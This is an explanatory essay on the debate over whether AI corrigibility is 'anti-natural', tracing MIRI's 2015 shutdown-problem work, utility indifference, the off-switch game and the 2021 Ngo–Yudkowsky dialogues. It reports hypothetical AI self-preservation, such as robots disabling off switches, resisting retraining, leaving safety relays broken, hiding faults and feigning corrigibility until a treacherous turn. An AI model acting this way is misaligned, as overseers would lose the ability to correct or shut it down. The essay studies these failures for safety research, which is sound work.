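# Is corrigibility anti-natural? The debate in the 2021–2022 MIRI dialogues, "AGI Ruin" and the replies

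## What corrigibility and consequentialist reasoning mean, and what had been tried before 2021

In AI safety research, corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept, and not undermine, correction or shutdown by its operators. A program that halts when its programmer interrupts it is trivially corrigible. Researchers worry about more capable systems that can foresee the interruption and plan around it. In written conversations in late 2021, and again in a June 2022 list titled "AGI Ruin" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities about as broad as a person's), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that corrigibility is "anti-natural". He meant that the structure of capable reasoning works against it, so developers will find it hard to instil and easy to lose. Other researchers disputed the claim. Researchers had already spent several years trying to define corrigibility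 and write it into an agent's goals.

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, which began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute and took its present name in 2013. According to MIRI's own history, he realised between 2000 and 2003 that aligning smarter-than-human AI with humane values would be a problem, and the institute then moved most of its research onto it. His blog posts over the following years, on reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI, led to the community blog LessWrong, where much of the later argument about corrigibility took place. Nate Soares, whom MIRI's *Our Team* lists as its president, wrote most of its technical research agenda and was the first author of the paper that gave corrigibility a formal treatment.

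### Two senses of the word

MIRI released that paper on 18 October 2014. In the announcement, MIRI's *New paper* (2014), the institute called corrigibility a new problem area in "Friendly AI" research, its name at the time for the study of how to make advanced AI safe and beneficial. The authors presented the paper at a workshop in Austin, Texas, the following January. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, were four people: Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Yudkowsky from MIRI, and Stuart Armstrong from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. They call an agent corrigible if it "tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction", and they set out four requirements as a minimum:

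1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least notifies the programmers of the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems. Any agent that it builds must therefore be corrigible too.

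The last two requirements call for more than passivity. A machine that stops when someone presses the button but does nothing when the button comes loose does not meet them. The paper says that failure to produce corrigible agents would be reason enough to abandon a project or a whole approach.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, used the word more broadly in a post of 10 June 2017, also titled *Corrigibility*. He wanted AI systems that help him find out whether he has built the right AI and correct any mistakes, keep him informed about the AI's behaviour, help him make better decisions and clarify his own preferences, and help him acquire resources and stay in effective control of them. The systems should also ensure that later AI systems go on doing all this. An agent with these properties is corrigible in his sense, which he described as the broadest possible one. (Christiano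 believed that the concept came from Yudkowsky and the name from Robert Miles.)

An assistant could meet all four of the 2015 requirements and still fall short of Christiano's. Suppose it halts on command, tells no lies and keeps its off button working, but never mentions that its operators have seriously misunderstood a report, even though it can see that they have. It would fall short because the operators are no longer well informed and will be unpleasantly surprised. Christiano's sense describes a helper that works to keep people in charge, while the 2015 sense mostly describes an agent that does not interfere with correction and keeps the means of correction intact. The distinction matters for what came later because Christiano also argued that corrigibility in his sense is comparatively easy to reach, and a reader thinking only of the off button will misjudge that claim.

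### Why a coffee robot would guard its switch

Yudkowsky's claim is about what he and others call consequentialist reasoning, which means choosing outputs by searching for ones that lead to highly scored outcomes. The term describes how a mind works, whatever its goals, and is unrelated to consequentialism in ethics, the theory that right acts are those with the best results. The usual formal model is an agent with a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number. The agent tries to make that number as high as possible on average.

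Suppose a robot's utility depends only on delivering one cup of coffee, with a score of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. It estimates a probability of 0.1 that someone will press its off switch before the coffee arrives. Disabling the switch would lower its score by 0.01, perhaps because doing so takes a little time. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90. If it disables the switch, its score is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. An agent that chooses the action with the higher expected score therefore disables the switch.

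A robot told to fetch coffee has an incentive to avoid being switched off solely because it can't deliver the coffee once it has stopped. Its goal includes nothing about the switch or survival. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes this example from Stuart Russell, a co-author, who had said that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The paper responds to a view then common in public debate, that an AI would have no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody programmed it to value its own existence.

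The arithmetic would be much the same if the robot's goal were a delivered letter or a finished calculation instead of a cup of coffee. Disabling the switch is worthwhile whenever the probability of a press, multiplied by what the robot would lose from a press, exceeds what it would lose by disabling the switch. Here those values are 0.1 and 0.01. This is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals make the same intermediate steps useful, such as staying switched on. Stephen Omohundro had made the general case in 2008. The robot would leave its switch alone if it put the chance of a press below 0.01, but that is not very reassuring, since operators are most likely to reach for the switch when the robot is doing something they dislike.

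The same reasoning covers changes to the goal itself. Suppose the robot learns that its makers meant it to bring tea and that they are on their way to reprogram it. Its current utility function assigns 0 to a future in which it brings tea. Soares and colleagues stress that an agent can know what its programmers intended and still have an incentive to stop them from installing that goal. The robot also has an incentive to hide the mismatch between its goal and the intended one. It might bring tea only as long as its makers can correct it, a possibility that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn.

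Soares and colleagues point out that it is easy to make a simple agent stop when a button is pressed, and that the trouble starts only when the agent can consider options such as disabling the button's code, talking the operators out of pressing it, or building a copy without a button. The argument also applies only to agents that score outcomes and search for the best one. Much of the disagreement in 2021 and 2022 was about whether AI systems that learn from data will come to reason like that, and how completely.

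### Utility indifference

If the coffee robot's trouble lies in its utility function, an obvious remedy is to write a better one. Soares and colleagues worked on a small version of this task called the shutdown problem, which is to design a capable agent that neither resists being shut down nor tries to cause it. They chose the problem because shutdown is the simplest form of correction and shows the difficulties on a small scale, not because they planned to put shutdown buttons on real machines. They proposed that a satisfactory utility function would make the agent shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, give it no incentive to prevent or cause a press, and lead it to build successors and helpers only if those also obeyed shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its ordinary goal.

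One quick fix is a penalty that subtracts 0.5 from the score of any plan in which the coffee robot disables its switch. The score for disabling it then drops from 0.99 to 0.49, well below 0.90. But the robot can still gain by persuading the person at the switch to go away, or by some other method that the designers did not think to penalise. The authors also object that an agent under penalties still searches for ways around its operators. They hold that a design is already wrong if it runs a search that would harm people if it succeeded, even if everyone expects the search to fail. They remark that someone whose toaster burns bread should not fix it by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil.

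A second fix is to give the robot a fixed score c for shutting down properly after the switch is pressed. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.9 + 0.1c to the coffee robot, and disabling it is worth 0.99. If c is below 0.9, the robot disables the switch. If c is above 1, the robot does better by pressing the switch itself, and if it cannot reach the switch, it may do something alarming so that a person will press it. Soares and colleagues prove in general that an agent will give up some utility to prevent the press if the reward for shutdown is low enough, and to cause the press if the reward is high enough. The coffee robot behaves well when c is between 0.9 and 1, but this range shrinks as the penalty for disabling the switch falls. If disabling it lowers the robot's score by only 0.001, c has to lie between 0.99 and 1.

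Nor does the right number stay put. An agent that starts out with the two branches in balance may then win the lottery, as the authors put it, and find that continued operation is suddenly worth much more than shutdown. A fixed reward cannot track that. Armstrong had devised a technique, utility indifference, that replaces the fixed reward with a correction term which the agent recalculates for each action. In simplified notation, let N be the ordinary score (coffee), S the score for shutting down properly, and *a* the agent's first action, taken before anybody decides about the switch. The combined utility U is:

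U = N, if nobody presses the switch

U = S + f(*a*), if somebody presses it

f(*a*) = E[N | no press; *a*] − E[S | press; *a*]

E stands for the average score the agent expects. E[N | no press; *a*] is the ordinary score it expects after action *a* in cases where nobody presses, and E[S | press; *a*] is the shutdown score it expects in cases where somebody does. The correction f replaces the expected value of the shutdown branch with that of the other branch. Both branches then have the same expected value for every first action, so the agent gains nothing by shifting probability from one to the other.

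For the coffee robot, the branch without a press is worth 1. Let S be 0 for a robot that has halted, so that f is 1. Leaving the switch alone now yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (0 + 1) = 1, while disabling it still yields 0.99, so the robot leaves it alone. If someone does press the switch, the robot halts, because f depends only on its earlier action and it can now improve only S. On these two points the formula does what its designers wanted.

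The correction term removes the robot's reason to maintain its shutdown mechanism. Suppose the relay that cuts the robot's motors after a press has worn out, replacing it would delay the coffee by an amount worth 0.001, and S gives −100 to a robot that keeps moving after a press. If the robot replaces the relay, the branch without a press is worth 0.999, and the correction brings the shutdown branch to 0.999 as well. If it leaves the relay broken, the branch without a press is worth 1. In the shutdown branch S is −100, so f becomes 1 + 100 = 101, and the total is again 1. The robot therefore does better by 0.001 if it leaves the relay broken, whether or not anyone presses the button, because the correction term fully offsets the −100.

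Soares and colleagues prove that this holds however small the saving and however large the loss at shutdown. In their example, an agent is about to write the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It will accept no inconvenience at all to make the machines obey a stop command, and the same applies whenever it acquires new hardware or rewrites its own code. This is a central defect because *Utility indifference*, an entry on Arbital, an online reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote, defines the goal as an AI that does not want to cause or prevent a press of the switch but does want to preserve the switch and its function, even when it could modify itself. Armstrong's own version of the technique avoids this failure, according to the 2015 paper, but gives the agent reason to act as if it held false beliefs, which can lead it into bad gambles.

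The 2015 formula has a different form of that false-belief problem. Because the two branches always match, the agent rates every action by what would follow if nobody pressed the switch. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss that the agent values at 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. If the agent can build a small arm that presses the agent's switch whenever the coin lands tails, the formula values the arm at 10, because the coin has landed heads in every case without a press. The agent therefore builds it, even though the arm doesn't change the coin's odds.

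The authors call this managing the news, a phrase from the philosopher David Lewis. It is harmless with a coin and a small arm. But an agent that cannot reach its own switch might commit itself to destructive acts whenever things go badly, so that people will shut it down in exactly those cases. Conversely, an agent that expects its operators to stop it after an event it rates as very good news has an incentive to change the operators.

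Another difficulty is that nobody knows how to write S. An agent that runs on one computer can save its state and cut the power. But an agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it stopped every machine at once, and if it had to dismantle the work first, it would need to keep running for hours or days. The conditions are also in tension with each other. The agent should preserve its shutdown behaviour and otherwise maximise its ordinary goal, but it is unclear how much of that goal it should give up to preserve the behaviour. Telling it to give up as much as necessary would be a bad answer, because it could then spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it can still be turned off.

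The authors thought the coin-toss problem might be solved by a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases, one that asks what an action would cause instead of what it would be evidence for. The maintenance problem looked harder to them, because the reimbursement that produces it is central to the balancing method. They concluded that no solution to the shutdown problem yet existed. They also raised the possibility of giving up utility maximisation, but didn't know what could replace it. In 2022, people disputed what the lack of a formula implied about corrigibility in general. The 2015 results cover only a narrow case, a three-step model of an agent whose designers write its utility function by hand, and the authors expected the eventual theory to look nothing like it.

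### The off-switch game and fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, working with Russell at the University of California, Berkeley, diagnosed the problem differently. In the 2015 setup, the robot takes its goal as given, so a press of the switch gives it no evidence about whether the goal was right. If the robot instead aims to serve a person's utility function but does not know exactly what that function is, a person reaching for the switch is evidence that the robot has misjudged.

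They turned this into a game between a robot and a human. The robot has a plan and moves first. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which has a value of 0. Or it can announce the plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The human knows what the plan is worth to her, but the robot has only a probability distribution over that value.

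Suppose the robot thinks the plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting alone yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits, a human who knows what she wants permits the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad, which yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The difference of 4 is the expected loss that the human's veto prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. They compare this result to the decision theory theorem that free information never has negative expected value. The robot in this game keeps its off switch because the switch is useful to it, whereas the 2015 formula aimed only for indifference.

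Whether the robot should defer depends heavily on the human's competence. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) gives the example of a self-driving car that takes a small child to preschool alone. The car's task is clear and the child's judgement is poor, so nobody would want the car to let the child switch it off. The paper models a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake, and finds that deference depends on the balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's unreliability. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which grew out of a workshop linked to MIRI, extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human error and reduces the robot's choice to five statistics. A cruder model, in which the human gives the wrong answer one time in twenty regardless of the stakes, is enough to show the effect. The table adds this human to the example above, along with a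 delay that lowers the payoff by 0.2. The 2016 game has no penalty for waiting.

| Chance that the plan is good | Act alone | Wait for an informed human | Wait, with a delay costing 0.2 | Wait for a human who errs 1 time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.7 | 9.4 |

In the first row, the robot waits in every case. In the second, it is nearly sure that the plan is good, so the human's veto adds only 0.1 to its expected payoff. The robot therefore stops deferring if waiting lowers the payoff by 0.2 or if the human occasionally makes mistakes. With that delay, the robot in this example stops asking once its confidence in the plan passes 0.98.

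Designers could respond by keeping the robot artificially unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less useful, since a robot that doubts itself more than its evidence warrants makes worse choices, and the loss grows with the number of options. They advised designers to represent the real uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. This advice is sensible for a fixed amount of evidence, but it also means that the robot's incentive to defer fades as it gets more evidence.

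MIRI's researchers turned this into an objection called "fully updated deference". An AI that defers only because it is unsure of human wishes stops deferring once it is sure. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes MIRI's article on this objection as an attempt to convince the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's group at Berkeley, that its preferred approach to safety would not work.

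The objection applies even before the AI has finished learning. An AI that can foresee becoming sure of what people value can avoid being shut down now, study them until it is sure, and then act on what it learned. In the first row of the table, a robot that disables its switch, works out the plan's true value by other means and then chooses correctly gets 6, the same as if it waited for a perfect human, minus whatever payoff it loses by studying. If the human errs one time in twenty, this does better than waiting as long as the loss from studying is less than 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this gap. In their game the human's decision is the only source of information about the objective, and they noted that with other sources the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs and decide afterwards.

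How much this matters depends on what the AI ends up learning. If it learns what people really value, its refusal to be switched off may do little harm, because it will do what they would have wanted. The danger is an AI whose designers set the wrong limits on what it can learn. The post on Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is uncertain only about the colour. Such an AI has a reason to ask people about the colour but no reason to let them stop it from making paperclips.

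Soares and colleagues had made the same point in 2015 with an AI whose task is to maximise people's internal satisfaction. Such an AI would be eager to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Christiano raised a similar concern in his 2017 post about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework from the Berkeley group behind the off-switch game. He wrote that if the AI's way of inferring a person's values departs even slightly from what the person would conclude on reflection, the two can become adversaries.

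So uncertainty about the goal protects against errors the designers listed as possible, but gives little protection against an error in the list itself. For MIRI that was a serious shortcoming, since corrigibility was meant to provide a way out when the designers had made a mistake without knowing it.

By 2021, then, researchers had tried making the agent indifferent to the switch and making it unsure of its goal. Christiano rejected both as models of what he had in mind. The agent he described turns off when its overseer presses the button because the overseer prefers that it turn off, and he thought that AI systems could learn such preferences from human supervision. The argument over whether any of this could survive in a highly capable system then ran through the following texts:

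- November 2021: *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty*, a written conversation between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which MIRI published as part of a series.
- December 2021: *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, a reply by the researcher Steven Byrnes.
- 21 January 2022: issue 171 of the *Alignment Newsletter*, in which its editor, Rohin Shah, summarised the debate.
- 28 February 2022: *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, the last discussion log in MIRI's series.
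- June 2022: Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect catastrophe, four of which (items 21 to 24) bear on corrigibility.
- June 2022: *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano's response to the list.
- August 2022: *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, in which members of that team recorded item by item how far they agreed.

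## Ngo and Yudkowsky on obedience as a goal

MIRI arranged for Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky to talk by text on Discord, with Nate Soares moderating and a few spectators. They talked for several hours on 5 September 2021 and again on 8 September, and MIRI published a lightly edited log that November. In a preface dated 6 November, Yudkowsky asked readers not to present anything in it as his main idea. He wrote that what he stressed depended on what the other person found hard to accept, so someone other than Ngo would have drawn out different answers.

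Most of the first session was about whether an AI could prove theorems or do alignment research without also becoming dangerous. Towards the end, Ngo remarked that people would use early advanced systems to produce a very large amount of data that rewards AIs for following human instructions. He then claimed that "something like deontology" is a fairly natural way for minds to operate. In ethics, deontology judges acts by rules or duties rather than by their results. Ngo was using the term for any mind that works that way, whatever its morals. Yudkowsky answered that if this were true, bureaucracies and books of regulations would be far more efficient than they are.

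Ngo decided he had phrased the point badly and restated it in terms of obedience. A mind with obedience as its rough goal seemed just as plausible to him as one with paperclips as its goal, the field's stock example of a simple, arbitrary goal. If developers trained an agent on a large amount of data that roughly rewarded obedience, he thought, obedience would by default constrain the agent about as strongly as the survival instinct constrains people. He granted that people do plenty of things that go against that instinct, but he called this level of strength a pretty good starting point.

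### Correlates of the target

Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo meant a constraint as strong as the human instinct to explicitly maximise inclusive genetic fitness. The question was ironic, since people have no such instinct. Inclusive genetic fitness measures how well an organism passes on its genes, through its own offspring and through its relatives. Natural selection optimised for it over the whole history of life, but produced desires that used to go together with fitness instead of a desire for fitness itself. Yudkowsky had given an example in a 2007 essay. A squirrel that eats a nut today may have more offspring months later, because the nut becomes fat that helps it survive the winter and mate. The squirrel eats the nut because it likes nuts, without working out any of these consequences.

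Ngo replied that the comparison was unfair to obedience. Our ancestors could not understand the concept of genetic fitness and did not know how to achieve it, so it is no surprise that evolution failed to make them pursue it directly. He did not add that an AI that has learned from human language might well have the concept of obedience, in which case training could direct the AI toward it.

Yudkowsky admitted that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's parameters during training, works very differently from a search over genes, but he still expected the same result. He said that optimising really hard for one thing gets you "contextual correlates" of it, meaning things that accompany the target in training but may not elsewhere. He counted this among the big fundamental problems of alignment. Ngo said the correlate he had most often seen discussed was doing what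 earns a high rating from a human instead of what the human wants. He asked whether Yudkowsky worried about that one in particular or about correlates in general, but Yudkowsky moved on without answering.

Trainers might reward a warehouse robot for stopping when a supervisor tells it to. They can score only what they see, so they reward the robot only when someone is watching. A robot whose goal is to stop when told would earn the same scores as one whose goal is to avoid bad marks. The two would behave differently on the night shift, when a supervisor calls "stop" over a loudspeaker and no camera is running.

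This is a serious worry about training, but it applies to any target. Developers who trained hard for paperclips would presumably get a system that pursues correlates of paperclips, so the worry can't by itself show that obedience is the less natural goal. But missing the target matters more with obedience. "Paperclips" stands in for any arbitrary goal, and a system that pursues staples instead is just as capable and dangerous. If training for obedience produces something close to it instead, the system may not be correctable at all.

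### The rulebook

Yudkowsky said he also saw basic structural reasons why a desire for paperclips would be much easier to train than obedience, even if developers could instil exactly the simple desire they intended. When Ngo asked what the reasons were, Yudkowsky began by asking why a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer.

Before getting an answer, Ngo narrowed his claim. He agreed that one cannot simply replace consequentialist reasoning with rules, but he doubted that, among high-level concepts, goals about outcomes are any more natural for a mind than rule-like goals.

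Yudkowsky answered that reality is complicated, so pursuing even a simple goal produces complicated behaviour. People write regulations, he said, because they don't trust one another. Someone who fears that a bureaucrat won't reason honestly towards a goal does the reasoning himself and gives the bureaucrat a list of requirements that should produce the desired result if obeyed. A list that worked would need a vast number of entries of the form "if you observe this, do that" to cover all the details of the world. A general intelligence instead observes the situation, models it and searches for an action itself.

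Some arithmetic shows the size of the problem. Say a forager takes note of twenty yes-or-no facts before deciding what to do: whether it rained, whether the berries are ripe, whether there are fresh tracks by the stream. Those facts can combine in 2²⁰ ways, a little over a million. A book with a separate instruction for each combination would have a million entries, and one more fact would double it. The forager carries no such book. She wants food by nightfall, she knows how rain and berries and animals behave, and she works out the one answer that today requires. (Many of the million entries would repeat one another, so a clever drafter could shorten the book a good deal.)

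Ngo said that he agreed with everything Yudkowsky had just said about reality being complicated, and he withdrew his original claim about deontology as far too general. He had meant it to probe which kinds of thinking Yudkowsky regarded as natural. He did not withdraw his narrower doubt about high-level goals. Yudkowsky did not treat that doubt as settled, and suggested that they resume with why he thought obedience was unnatural compared with paperclips.

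Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who funds work on AI safety, read the log and added a different defence of rules. He thought that deontology has more to do with coordination than with optimisation. Agents that follow rules are easier for others to reason about, and so easier to trust. He thought people accept some loss of competence in return, which he called a "competence tax", and that they do so with non-human optimisers too. Ngo agreed that this was a good reason to want agents that are deontological at some high level. But it has no bearing on whether training would produce them. By granting that following rules reduces competence, Tallinn also concedes part of Yudkowsky's case.

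### Whether the rulebook argument reaches obedience

Ngo had proposed obedience as a goal, not a mind that looks up its actions in a book. The goal of doing what an operator asks is about as short as "food by nightfall", and an assistant with that goal would fill in the details in the same way. If the operator tells it to get the boiler working by evening, it has to find the fault, obtain a part and plan the repair, and nobody needs to write a rule for each make of boiler. Judged by length, obedience looks about as easy a goal as making paperclips. Yudkowsky's point is a strong argument against choosing actions by rules, and Ngo accepted it, but as it stands it has little force against obedience as a goal.

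Daniel Kokotajlo, whose *Agency* (2021) gives his own account of goal-directed minds, largely agreed with Yudkowsky about alignment but found the remark about bureaucracies unconvincing. In a comment on the published log, he wrote that if people were naturally consequentialist, bureaucracies would work better than they do, because officials would treat the rules as helpful guidelines. He added that books of regulations work surprisingly well. Yudkowsky replied that he had never claimed people were perfect consequentialists, only that they get things done to the extent that their inner workings resemble consequentialist reasoning.

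The argument does have some force if the short goal is read as an outcome, namely that the assistant carries out as many instructions as possible. Suppose its operator normally gives ten a day. Today she will notice a fault after the fifth and order the assistant to shut down, which would bring the day's total to six. If the assistant hides the fault, she never gives that order and the total is ten. The assistant has then carried out more instructions without disobeying any, so it has the same reason as the coffee robot to stay switched on.

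If obedience instead governs conduct at each moment, the assistant must never act against an instruction it has already received. Later instructions then add nothing to a score, so the assistant no longer has a reason to hide the fault. But hiding it is still permitted, since the operator has said nothing about faults. The trainers will have to add that the assistant must report faults, that it must not talk the operator out of giving orders, and what it should do when two operators disagree. How complicated obedience is when spelled out properly depends on whether each gap needs its own clause, in which case the clauses start to add up to the book that Yudkowsky described, or whether one idea that a mind can learn from examples covers them all, as "don't go behind her back" more or less does for a human employee.

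Ngo's position came to resemble the version about conduct. Rohin Shah's draft summary of the debate that November said Ngo was proposing systems whose goals concern properties of their plans and not outcomes in the world, such as corrigibility and deference to a user. Ngo asked for a change, and the emails in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) give his wording: systems whose primary aim is to produce plans with certain properties that "aren't just about outcomes in the world". In Shah's summary, Yudkowsky answers that such systems are certainly possible but difficult, because these goals tend to weaken consequentialist reasoning, and that the first AGI will probably not look like that. Yudkowsky emailed corrections to other passages but not to this one. This objection is about lost capability and is separate from the length of a rulebook.

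### Homework

Ngo and Yudkowsky did not return directly to obedience and paperclips when they met again on 8 September. Ngo said he expected that thread to be less useful than starting from Yudkowsky's description of a search for inputs that lead to high-scoring results. Yudkowsky said that some general points are very hard to convey by talking at people. If you persuade someone that their perpetual motion machine won't work, he said, they come back with a more complicated one whose flaw they can no longer follow. He recalled the physicist Richard Feynman's story about students who had learned a rule for which materials polarise light but did not realise that it applied to sunlight coming off water.

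Yudkowsky said that maybe nobody can understand why corrigibility is "unnatural" without repeatedly trying to solve the shutdown problem and seeing each attempt fail. After that, a student would see Stuart Russell's uncertain AI run into the problem of fully updated deference. With luck, the student would begin to notice an informal pattern, that corrigibility runs contrary to the structure of things that are good at optimisation.

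Yudkowsky expected even the exercises to fail. They only work within the framework of expected utility, which the coffee robot uses to choose. He thought students who saw every design fail there would blame expected utility and say they would build an agent that optimises well without it. To answer them, he would have to teach them that any capable mind relies on certain structures of thought, whether or not anyone writes down a utility function. He had tried to explain this in an essay on coherence, but it had not been enough, because readers had not worked through as many problems as he had and, he believed, lacked his particular talent for this one. He said he did not know how to solve that. At Soares's suggestion, he and Ngo went back to arguing about particulars, first cats and then planning.

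Yudkowsky's account of how the lesson fails also shows the weak point in the argument. Failed shutdown designs are evidence about agents with explicit utility functions. Applying that evidence to capable minds in general requires a further claim about what makes any such mind capable, and the students who want to build something else are questioning that claim. They might be wrong, but the exercises can't show that.

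Ngo raised a related complaint in the public discussion that November. He could not tell whether Yudkowsky's abstraction was defined well enough to predict anything, so he was not yet asking whether real AI systems would resemble it. He compared his position to hearing George Soros announce a prediction of his theory of reflexivity. He would have preferred a full explanation, but since that was evidently hard to give, he had asked for impressive predictions made in advance. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong test, since nobody would have asked Newton to prove the worth of calculus by producing a valuable object made with it. Shah and Yudkowsky reproduce the exchange, in which neither Ngo nor Yudkowsky gave way. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a much later post defending MIRI's view, allows that readers are basically right to resist such confidence about something that has never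 happened, unless somebody addresses the point specifically.

Soares came nearest to supplying the missing explanation, in notes he shared on 12 September. He compared a plan that can reach a distant goal to a laser that has to hit a small target. The laser must refocus in fog and get around mirrors, so correcting for interference is part of what makes it work. In this analogy, shutting the AI down scatters the beam, and changing its goal puts up mirrors. People who want corrigibility are asking for a plan that overcomes every disturbance except these two. Yudkowsky called it a good analogy and said it conveyed, at least to him, why corrigibility is contrary to powerful planning and not merely separate from it.

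As evidence, Yudkowsky cited a workshop where people had spent several days proposing more and more complicated descriptions of a system that would let itself be shut down, and others had refuted every one. He dismissed the solutions that outsiders occasionally publish. In one kind, he said, researchers take a system that learns only from situations it has already been in and cannot imagine new ones, leave shutdowns out of its training, and find that it has not learned to avoid them. That is a fair objection to treating such results as evidence about systems that plan. The analogy explains why deference would have to be an exception built into a capable planner. It does not show how hard it is for training to produce that exception, and Yudkowsky never called it impossible. He had told Ngo on 5 September that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future one could build a superintelligence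 that thinks 2 + 2 = 5.

### A dispute about simplicity

After publication, Kokotajlo and a co-author posted a comment that restated part of the disagreement as one about how simple corrigibility is. Developers train large neural networks to be effective, which in the comment means able to steer the future better than people can. They want a system that is effective and corrigible, and the fear is that they will get one that is effective and deceptive but appears corrigible. Kokotajlo and the co-author attributed two claims to Yudkowsky, noting that both were their own reading of him. The first is that corrigibility is much more complex than deception. Deceiving people is useful for almost any goal, so an effective system acquires deception by default, whereas a corrigible system has to make fine distinctions between good and bad ways of influencing people. The second is that making an effective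 system corrigible tends to make it less effective, while deception does not reduce effectiveness and sometimes increases it.

They put Ngo and Shah on the other side, with the argument that training is strongly biased towards learning human preferences because the data developers use to select systems is full of them. A system needn't grasp every nuance to learn that people generally do not want to die or be manipulated. They also recalled a question, which they thought had come from Shah, about why corrigibility should be a much narrower target than those today's systems already hit, such as writing coherent English, which no random network does. Shah replied that this put his case too favourably, and that the real question is why a system that is both effective and corrigible should be so much narrower a target.

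Kokotajlo and his co-author suspected that the two sides start from different pictures. In their view, someone who pictures the code of an expected-utility maximiser and tries to edit it until the agent is corrigible will find that they don't know how, and that the addition would be many orders of magnitude longer than the original. MIRI's experience fits the claim that they won't know how. The claim about length is a guess, because nobody can measure code that nobody knows how to write. MIRI's 2015 correction term was a single line, though it failed. If any part has to be very long, it may be the description of a proper shutdown.

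Thinking about people gives the opposite impression, Kokotajlo and his co-author argue in their comment. You could be corrigible if you tried, and you might well have tried if your parents had "lovingly but strictly" raised you that way. They expected Yudkowsky to answer, in effect, that people are stupid, and that AIs may be similarly stupid at first, so crude training in obedience may work on them but should stop working as they get smarter.

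Another commenter questioned the example itself, asking whether history offers any case of such a person whose obedience was not constantly rewarded as part of some larger game, such as the pursuit of status. A soldier who follows orders also earns his pay, wins promotion and stays out of prison, so an observer could explain his conduct equally well by a wish to obey or a wish to advance himself. The warehouse robot raises the same problem. The commenter said it is unclear that "corrigible" describes such people better than "deceptive", but thought it may be easier to make an AI truly corrigible than a person, because people probably have built-in drives for survival and status.

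## Ngo and Yudkowsky on an AI that only writes plans

Soares's laser stands for a plan, and Ngo had spent much of the 8 September session asking whether an AI could be extremely good at making plans without pursuing any of them itself. Its operators could then switch it off whenever they liked, since its reasoning would give it no motive to stop them. Yudkowsky thought this separation was much harder to achieve than it looks, and had begun to explain why in the first session.

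### Red cars and blue cars

In his first conversation with Yudkowsky, on 5 September, Ngo suggested that people might build AIs that understand the world far better than humans do but are far less "agentic", meaning less inclined to pursue goals. He thought a system that learns mainly by making predictions would lack much of the mental machinery people use to get what they want.

Yudkowsky answered that a system trained only to drive red cars would still be very close to one that drives blue cars, because the skill doesn't depend on the paint. The system might never need to drive a blue car, but a small change would be enough to make it do so. He thought that finding a clever solution to a hard scientific problem and finding a clever way to take over the world similarly have a great deal in common.

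The comparison allows for a driver that can handle blue cars but refuses to. Yudkowsky said that developers could at least ask for that, but they should not expect a driver to lack the ability merely because nobody trained it to drive them. So leaving the dangerous skills out of training will not by itself make an AI safe. Developers have to instil the refusal, which brings them back to corrigibility.

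This argument depends on whether doing research and taking over the world are related like driving red cars and driving blue cars, or like driving cars and piloting submarines. Yudkowsky argued that people who don't know what two abilities have in common will predictably overestimate how easy it is to have one without the other. Ngo replied that people who don't know how human abilities work will also tend to make the opposite mistake and lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be too quick to assume that any thinking being must both see and hear.

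Yudkowsky pointed out, as evidence, that people design cars without a part of the brain for it. He also cited GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The economist Robin Hanson, who had debated the future of AI with him in 2008, had expected developers to train separate systems for many narrow subjects, but GPT-3 handled a wide range with a fairly simple design. Ngo thought GPT-3 partly supported his own side, since it could do many reasoning tasks while showing little sign of goals. Yudkowsky called it a mass of memorised shallow patterns and suspected that making such models larger would not be enough to produce AGI. Both held these views in 2021, and much stronger models have since replaced GPT-3.

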